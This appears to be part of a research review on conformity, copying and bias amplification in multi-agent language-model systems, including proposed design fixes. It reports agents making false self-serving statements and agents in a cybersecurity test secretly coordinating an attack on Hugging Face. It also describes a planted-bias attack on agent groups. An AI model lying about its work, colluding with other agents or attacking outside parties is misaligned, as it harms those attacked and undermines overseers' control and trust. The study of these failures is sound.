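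This looks more like an agent's own history shaping its later output than a population reaching consensus, but owners may also have stopped supplying new material. One owner the researchers interviewed noticed that their agent, which wrote about affordable food, kept responding to the same things, and broadened its subject to finance. In a survey of 53 owners, those with more varied agents were more likely to have recently changed the model settings, tools or information sources. The survey can't establish whether these changes made the agents more varied or whether owners who prefer variety were responsible for both.

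### Copying on a wiki

Better evidence of copying comes from a small public wiki that preserved what agents wrote and what each could see before writing. In June 2026, thousands of agents began using it to help one another pass a timed test, although nobody had asked them to cooperate. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards.

De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, modelled three decisions: which page to use, what name to adopt and which conventions to follow on a page. Each model had one adjustable parameter and assumed that agents copied what they saw. The models reproduced the crowding on a few pages, the frequency of the parts of agents' names, and conventions that were consistent within each page but differed between pages.

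That patchwork resembles the path dependence in naming games. The text on a page served as a shared memory for agents that had none of their own, so an early choice could outlast the agent that made it. However, the pages differed from the start and may have attracted agents with different tasks, which could also explain the patchwork. A stronger test would check whether a page's first few entries predict its later conventions better than its agents' tasks do.

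### The AI Village

The AI Village is a smaller group that researchers can follow for much longer. According to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*, its agents each have their own computer, pursue shared goals through a group chat, and have met every weekday since 1 April 2025. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the project began with four agents. Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve* later described 15 agents, which summarised each session for their long-term memory. A mistake in one of these summaries could therefore affect work weeks later.

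*The Best Lack All Conviction*, an observer's account, gives an example of stray material entering an agent's memory. A commenter sent the agents a line of poetry and said it was extremely important to remember it. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 saved the line in its memory file under a heading marked "CRITICAL". The observer also wondered why the group spent so much of the week on formatting errors when its goal was to start a newsletter.

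AI Digest's timeline of the project describes a similar diversion. During 11 days of trying to create a popular puzzle game, the agents spent most of their time on software faults and login problems. A language model wrote that summary, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. The faults may also really have blocked the work.

Agents in the Village also make false statements in their own favour. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports many of these from 16 models, each run for dozens to hundreds of hours, but no clear case of an agent planning to lie. If such a statement entered a summary, agents might treat it as fact in later sessions.

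None of these examples shows an early error changing what the group eventually did. Researchers could trace an entry such as the line of poetry through later memory files and check whether agents acted on it or repeated it to others. They would also need to follow ordinary entries, because observers are more likely to notice and report the strange ones that survive.

### Participation and belief in the Hugging Face incident

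In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. More than 50 agents joined a shared message board within hours of its first message. About 1,200 eventually joined the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Participation grew partly because OpenAI launched more batches of agents, so persuasion doesn't explain all of the growth.

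The agents also shared a false belief about how the test would score them, and this belief shaped much of their joint work. Earlier participants passed it on to newcomers, but it came from a published description of the test that agents could read, so some may have reached it independently.

Agents had set up another board about five hours before the one that attracted most of the activity, but they used the earlier one far less. Being first was evidently not enough to make a board the most used, though we can't tell from a single incident whether the later board succeeded by chance or because it worked better. The investigators also caution that their records were incomplete and that they relied heavily on sometimes unreliable AI agents to analyse them.

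### What would allow a causal reading

Fuller logs would remove some of these doubts. Moltbook's public data give the number of votes on a post but not who cast them, so researchers can't tell whether a voter had seen the earlier total. A useful log would record when the underlying model changed and everything in an agent's prompt before each action, including its memory, its owner's instructions and the order in which posts appeared. Even then, agents that saw a popular post might differ in other ways from those that didn't.

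Random assignment would deal with that problem. Moltbook could give a random half of its new posts one extra upvote and compare how the two halves fared over the following weeks. The site gets about 10,000 new posts a day, and 28 per cent normally receive a comment, so one day's posts would usually be enough to detect a difference of 2.5 percentage points in that share. To test influence on language, the site could randomly vary which posts new agents saw first and compare their writing a month later.

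An experiment on single posts still wouldn't show whether the whole site could have developed differently. That would take repeated runs from the same starting point. Hashemi and colleagues could do this in their song markets because they controlled all the agents. Moltbook can't be rerun this way because the agents' owners are part of the system and can't be reset.

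## Which design changes reduce amplification and lock-in?

In the threshold model of debate, a lean grows when conformity multiplied by the number of visible answers exceeds the sampling temperature. A designer can therefore raise the temperature, show each agent fewer answers or make agents less inclined to conform. Other changes affect which agents take part and when they read one another's answers. Several of these changes have reduced bias in experiments, but the largest improvements came from removing instructions that had probably caused the bias. Most of the other changes weaken agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones.

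### Higher and mixed temperatures

Raising the temperature is the easiest change. In Okawa's judging and investment tasks, it reduced the shared bias and improved performance, but the bias was still large even at a temperature of 1.5. When Okawa's agents chose between two neutral symbols, raising top-p, which lets a model draw from a wider range of likely words, also weakened consensus.

In her equation, a higher temperature weakens every influence on an agent, including its pull towards the correct answer. Raising it improves performance only if the shared bias did more harm than the added randomness does. That seems to have been true of the judging task, but it may not be true of a long calculation, where one wrong digit spoils the result. In the telephone-game chains, higher temperatures made some texts drift faster from their starting point.

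Okawa also gave agents different temperatures. The investment groups had two agents at each of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, and the judging groups had two at each of 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7.

| Measure | All agents at 1.5 | Mixed temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Investment: bias | 0.918 ± 0.010 | 0.898 ± 0.010 |
| Investment: return relative to the world market | 1.52 ± 0.11 | 1.61 ± 0.12 |
| Judging: bias | 0.895 ± 0.038 | 0.876 ± 0.003 |
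| Judging: agreement with people | 0.869 ± 0.010 | 0.878 ± 0.015 |

All four changes are in the hoped-for direction, but only the fall in investment bias is larger than both of its stated errors. The theory doesn't predict a change of that size, because at these temperatures the equation changes a group's average by less than 0.003 per round, on a scale from −1 to 1.

A wider mix of temperatures could make amplification worse. Whether a small lean grows depends on the average of 1/T, and one agent with a very low temperature raises that average a lot. Suppose conformity times visible answers is 1.2. If every agent has a temperature of 1.5, each round multiplies a small lean by 0.8, so it fades. If a third of the agents are at 0.5, a third at 1.5 and a third at 2.5, the average temperature is the same but the multiplier is 1.23, so the lean grows.

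### Fewer links

If each agent reads fewer answers, the others have less combined influence on it. In the earlier example with a conformity of 0.1, cutting the visible answers from nine to three lowers the critical temperature from 0.9 to 0.3. As this predicts, Okawa found weaker consensus in sparser groups choosing between neutral symbols.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether fewer links between agents would reduce stereotyping, using five cooperating agents that represented opposed social groups. The table gives the percentage of conversations on the BBQ questions in which no agent's final answer contained a stereotype.

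| Arrangement | Share of possible links | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 81.8 | 70.7 |
| Layered | 60% | 84.4 | 80.8 |
| Star | 40% | 85.7 | 82.9 |
| Chain | 40% | 86.9 | 83.9 |

Linking agents in a chain, rather than linking every agent to every other, cut the number of conversations ending in a stereotype by 28 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 45 per cent for Llama. Most of Llama's improvement came from removing the first 40 per cent of the links. The study gives no margins of error for these figures and no results for five agents that never communicate, so it is unclear whether the chain still amplified bias.

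The conversations may also have been too short to show whether the benefit lasts. A one-way chain of five agents would have 20 per cent of the possible links, so a figure of 40 per cent implies that neighbours read each other. An answer that starts at one end then needs four turns to reach the other, and the conversations lasted at most four turns. Sparse links may therefore have only delayed the spread of stereotypes, which could be tested by running the same groups for 20 turns.

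Removing links had almost no effect in one-way systems. Li, Gao and Wang arranged the same six roles in a parallel layout and in a fully connected one, which has more links. The last agent's Gini score, averaged over the eight models, was 0.187 in the parallel layout and 0.188 in the fully connected one. This fits the theory reasonably well, because information flows only forwards in both layouts, so neither has a loop of agents repeatedly reinforcing one another that removing links could weaken.

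### Mixed groups

Two experiments on mixing models seem to disagree. Okawa ran groups of three agents at a temperature of 1.2 and varied an added bias towards one option. Single-model groups of GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek V3 ended with average choices between −0.7 and 0.5, where −1 and 1 mean unanimity. Groups with one agent of each model ended between −0.5 and 0.2. She concludes that mixing models suppresses biased consensus.

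Li, Gao and Wang combined GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 in a sequence of four fully connected units. The Gini score rose to 2.04 times the first agent's score with GPT-4o-mini alone, 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1 alone and 1.44 times with both. They conclude that mixing models does not solve the problem.

The results are compatible, since the mixed group fell within the range of the uniform groups in both studies. The range from −0.7 to 0.5 covers three different models, so a mixed group that only averaged them would also have a narrower range. Okawa compares the mixed group with the most extreme uniform ones, whereas Li, Gao and Wang ask whether any amplification remains. Replacing a uniform group of the most biased model with a mixed group should reduce bias, but replacing a uniform group of the least biased model may increase it.

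The measures also differ. Okawa's average is signed, so agents that lean in opposite directions cancel each other out. Opposite preferences in different scenarios can't cancel in the Gini coefficient because it measures only how concentrated a choice is.

The relative Gini also does not show the mixed system's final score. In similar single-unit runs, the first agent scored about 0.26 with DeepSeek-R1 and 0.09 with GPT-4o-mini. If DeepSeek-R1 answered first in the mixed system, a ratio of 1.44 would mean a final score of about 0.37, higher than in either uniform system (about 0.31 and 0.17). If GPT-4o-mini answered first, the final score would be about 0.12, lower than in either.

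Okawa's equation predicted the mixed groups closely, even though she estimated its parameters from the uniform groups alone. It also shows why mixing can reduce bias without preventing lock-in. Suppose half the agents slightly prefer one option and half slightly prefer the other (h = 0.05 and −0.05), with β = 1.5 and J = 1 as in the earlier example. The preferences cancel, so neither option wins more often over many runs, but any chance lead within a run still grows until about 93 per cent of the agents agree. Preventing this requires agents that conform less, and a mixture helps only if it includes enough of them.

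### Changing instructions and roles

In the stereotype experiments, telling agents to cooperate or removing their group identities had a much larger effect than any change to temperature or links. In the four-agent version of Nguyen and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 Mini agents representing opposed groups avoided stereotypes in 26.7 per cent of BBQ conversations when told to compete and 84.3 per cent when told to cooperate. Competing agents without group identities avoided them in 86.5 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B agents with group identities avoided stereotypes in 17.7 per cent of conversations when competing and 40.6 per cent when cooperating, while competing agents without identities did so in 53.2 per cent.

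These changes have no drawbacks unless the task requires agents to represent groups or compete. But they probably work by removing a cause of bias rather than limiting its growth.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested defences against a planted bias. An attacker instructed one or more randomly chosen agents to favour or disadvantage a social group. Groups of GPT-4o-mini agents stayed fairly stable, but in groups of 16 Llama 3.1 8B agents, attacking two agents was enough to cause a noticeable decline. The researchers then compared four existing defences with "Neutral Boost", their own proposal to add more agents without a group identity. Two of the existing defences were written warnings, and two were invented memories of having resisted such an attack.

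Neutral Boost did best, but with Llama 3.1 8B at least 94 per cent of conversations still contained a stereotype. The results chart rescales this model's scores to make them easier to see, but the actual share of conversations without a stereotype ranged from 3 to 6 per cent. It is also unclear why Neutral Boost helped. All agents in the attack experiments had neutral identities, so adding neutral agents may simply have diluted the attacked ones. Each added agent also requires more model calls.

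In Li, Gao and Wang's chains, an agent that reviewed the others' reasoning reduced bias only temporarily. The Gini score fell from the analyst to the reflector in six of eight models, then rose from the reflector to the summariser in all eight. The average across models went from 0.156 to 0.137 and then to 0.171. Putting the reflector last might preserve the reduction, but Li, Gao and Wang did not test this. They suggest instead adding agents to oppose an emerging consensus.

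In their study of debating judges, Ma and colleagues added an agent that used PINE, a method for reducing bias in a single model. This reduced bias in debates but helped less with a meta-judge. When the meta-judge had to choose one of the verdicts, it chose PINE's less often than chance, even with only one alternative. Ma and colleagues suggest that meta-judges favour persuasive explanations because they can't recognise an unbiased verdict. PINE also ran on Qwen 1.5, an older model than its competitors, so its explanations may have been weaker. In either case, adding an unbiased agent helps only if the other agents take its answer into account.

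### Hiding who wrote what

Agents in a debate usually know which answer is their own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested whether this affects how agents update their answers. They looked at cases where an agent could read only one peer's answer and it differed from the agent's own. They use "conformity" in a narrower sense, to mean how often the agent then switches to the peer's answer, and "obstinacy" to mean how often it repeats its own.

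Their model is the urn from their work on debate and voting with one change: an agent adds w(self) to the weight of its own last answer and w(peer) to the weight of its peer's, and the two amounts can differ. The gap between conformity and obstinacy is

[weight on peer's answer − weight on own answer + w(peer) − w(self)] / total weight after the update

where the first two weights are those before the update. Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on its own answer and 2 on its peer's. If it adds 1 for itself and 4 for the peer, it will choose the peer's answer with probability 6/10, despite having started out more confident in its own. If it adds 1 for each, the probability is 3/7, or 43 per cent.

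Removing the labels prevents an agent from telling its own answer from its peer's. With Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, the gap fell from 0.608 to 0.024. The change requires no retraining or extra model calls, and agents still read all the arguments.

A gap near zero means that agents side with themselves and their peer about equally often, not that they side with whichever is right. In Choi and colleagues' model, two identical agents have the same chance of being right, so shifting weight from one to the other leaves their expected accuracy unchanged. If the agents differ in ability, hiding their identities could reduce accuracy, because a weak agent could no longer use identity to decide when to defer to a strong one.

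The effect of hiding identities also depends on the direction of the original bias. Most models deferred too much to their peers, but Mistral 7B was more obstinate than conformist on GSM8K. Hiding identities should make such a model conform more, which could make it less likely to resist when the group has drifted towards a wrong answer.

### Independent answers and shorter memories

Asking agents to answer alone first protects a group only if the final decision uses those independent answers. Agents answered alone first in all the debates of Okawa and Nguyen and colleagues, and bias still spread in many of them.

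Telling agents to think independently also isn't enough. In one of Li, Gao and Wang's layouts, a doctor agent was told to make its "own independent assessment" after reading the judge's reasoning. The doctor's Gini score was still higher than the judge's in seven of eight models, though part of the difference may be because the judge's role prompt stresses fairness.

Agents that answer separately and then vote cannot influence one another. In the comparison of debate and voting with five agents, voting matched or beat debate on average and used fewer model calls. However, voting still amplifies a bias the agents share, because the majority picks the favored answer more often than a single agent would. Picking one agent's answer at random would avoid this amplification, but it would also lose the accuracy that voting gains when agents are usually right.

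Shorter memory limits how long an early answer can influence later ones. When Li, Gao and Wang let each agent in a chain read only its immediate predecessor's answer, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 showed less amplification than when each agent read all the earlier answers. Some amplification remained, as expected, because the predecessor's answer already reflects those before it. Shorter memory also hurts performance when the history contains useful evidence. In Liu's text games, agents that received only a short note did far worse than agents with the full record.

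### Stopping early

Stopping a debate early gives agents fewer chances to abandon right answers and uses less compute. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) summarises mixed results. In one analysis it cites, debate improved the first draft in about 0.5 per cent of discussions and made it worse in about 0.8 per cent. In another, agents usually reached firm agreement within two or three rounds.

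Newer tests also support keeping debates short. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) tested debates of one to five rounds between Llama-3 and Gemma-2. Final accuracy was highest after one round, at 79.7 per cent, and Llama-3 sometimes got stuck in loops in longer debates. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026), agents read a few randomly chosen peers, and accuracy was close to its peak from round two to round five. Of the stopping rules tested, stopping at round three gave the highest average accuracy and used the fewest tokens.

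Some systems decide during a debate when to end it. The rule in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) has a model score the agents' agreement from 0 to 1 after each round and stops the debate when the accumulated evidence is strong enough. According to the paper, this saves computation but doesn't itself improve answers. It may even be harmful when a group is drifting towards a wrong answer, because the rule treats rapid agreement on that answer as success. *GAM-Agent* (2025) uses the agents' uncertainty instead and notes that a strict threshold wastes rounds, while a loose one ends the debate before deliberation can help.

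*Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a moderator model to decide when to stop a debate and to choose the final answer. With Llama 3.1 8B agents, the full system averaged 57.3 per cent accuracy over five tests. When the moderator only stopped the debate, accuracy was 52.3 per cent with a majority vote choosing the answer and 54.1 per cent with an untrained judge choosing it. When the moderator only chose the answer, after a fixed three rounds, accuracy was 51.9 per cent. Good timing alone therefore accounts for little of the system's accuracy.

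Even a cutoff at round two or three comes too late to prevent much of the bias. Nguyen and colleagues found that stereotypes emerged and spread most in the first round of communication. Among Ma and colleagues' debating judges, bias rose sharply after the first exchange and then stayed about level. Okawa's cold groups reached a biased consensus within a round or two. Stopping early mainly prevents later losses, such as those in Wynn and colleagues' debates, where agents gave up right answers in the second round.

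### The cost of weaker agreement

Making agents less responsive to one another usually slows agreement on a right answer as well as a wrong one. If each round multiplies a small lean by 1.5, the lean grows fivefold in about four rounds. With a multiplier of 1.1, the same growth takes about 17 rounds, whether the group is heading towards the right answer or the wrong one.

If the slight preference in the threshold model's worked example is now a pull towards the right answer, the example also shows what a group can lose. The conforming group (β = 1.5) ends 94 per cent right from an even split, but 91 per cent wrong if 80 per cent of its agents start wrong. The noisier group (β = 0.5) ends only 52.5 per cent right from either start. On average accuracy alone, the conforming group is the better choice unless nearly half of all debates start far enough on the wrong side.

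Besides average accuracy, though, it matters whether anyone can notice the errors. When the conforming group is wrong, it is almost unanimous, so an observer sees no sign of a problem. The noisier group's disagreement shows that the question is unsettled, which is useful if a person or another system can check the answer. Designers of a medical or legal system might accept many more disagreements to avoid a few confident errors, but there is little reason to do so when a group only needs to agree on a file format.

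Changes that bring in evidence can avoid this trade-off, because they affect right and wrong answers differently. In Ren and colleagues' chains, an external check against the original examples repaired many of the errors. It did not reduce the planted bias, because a check works only against errors it can detect. In Chen and colleagues' debates, agents that had to supply missing evidence and check their quotations found slightly more errors than agents that only sought agreement.
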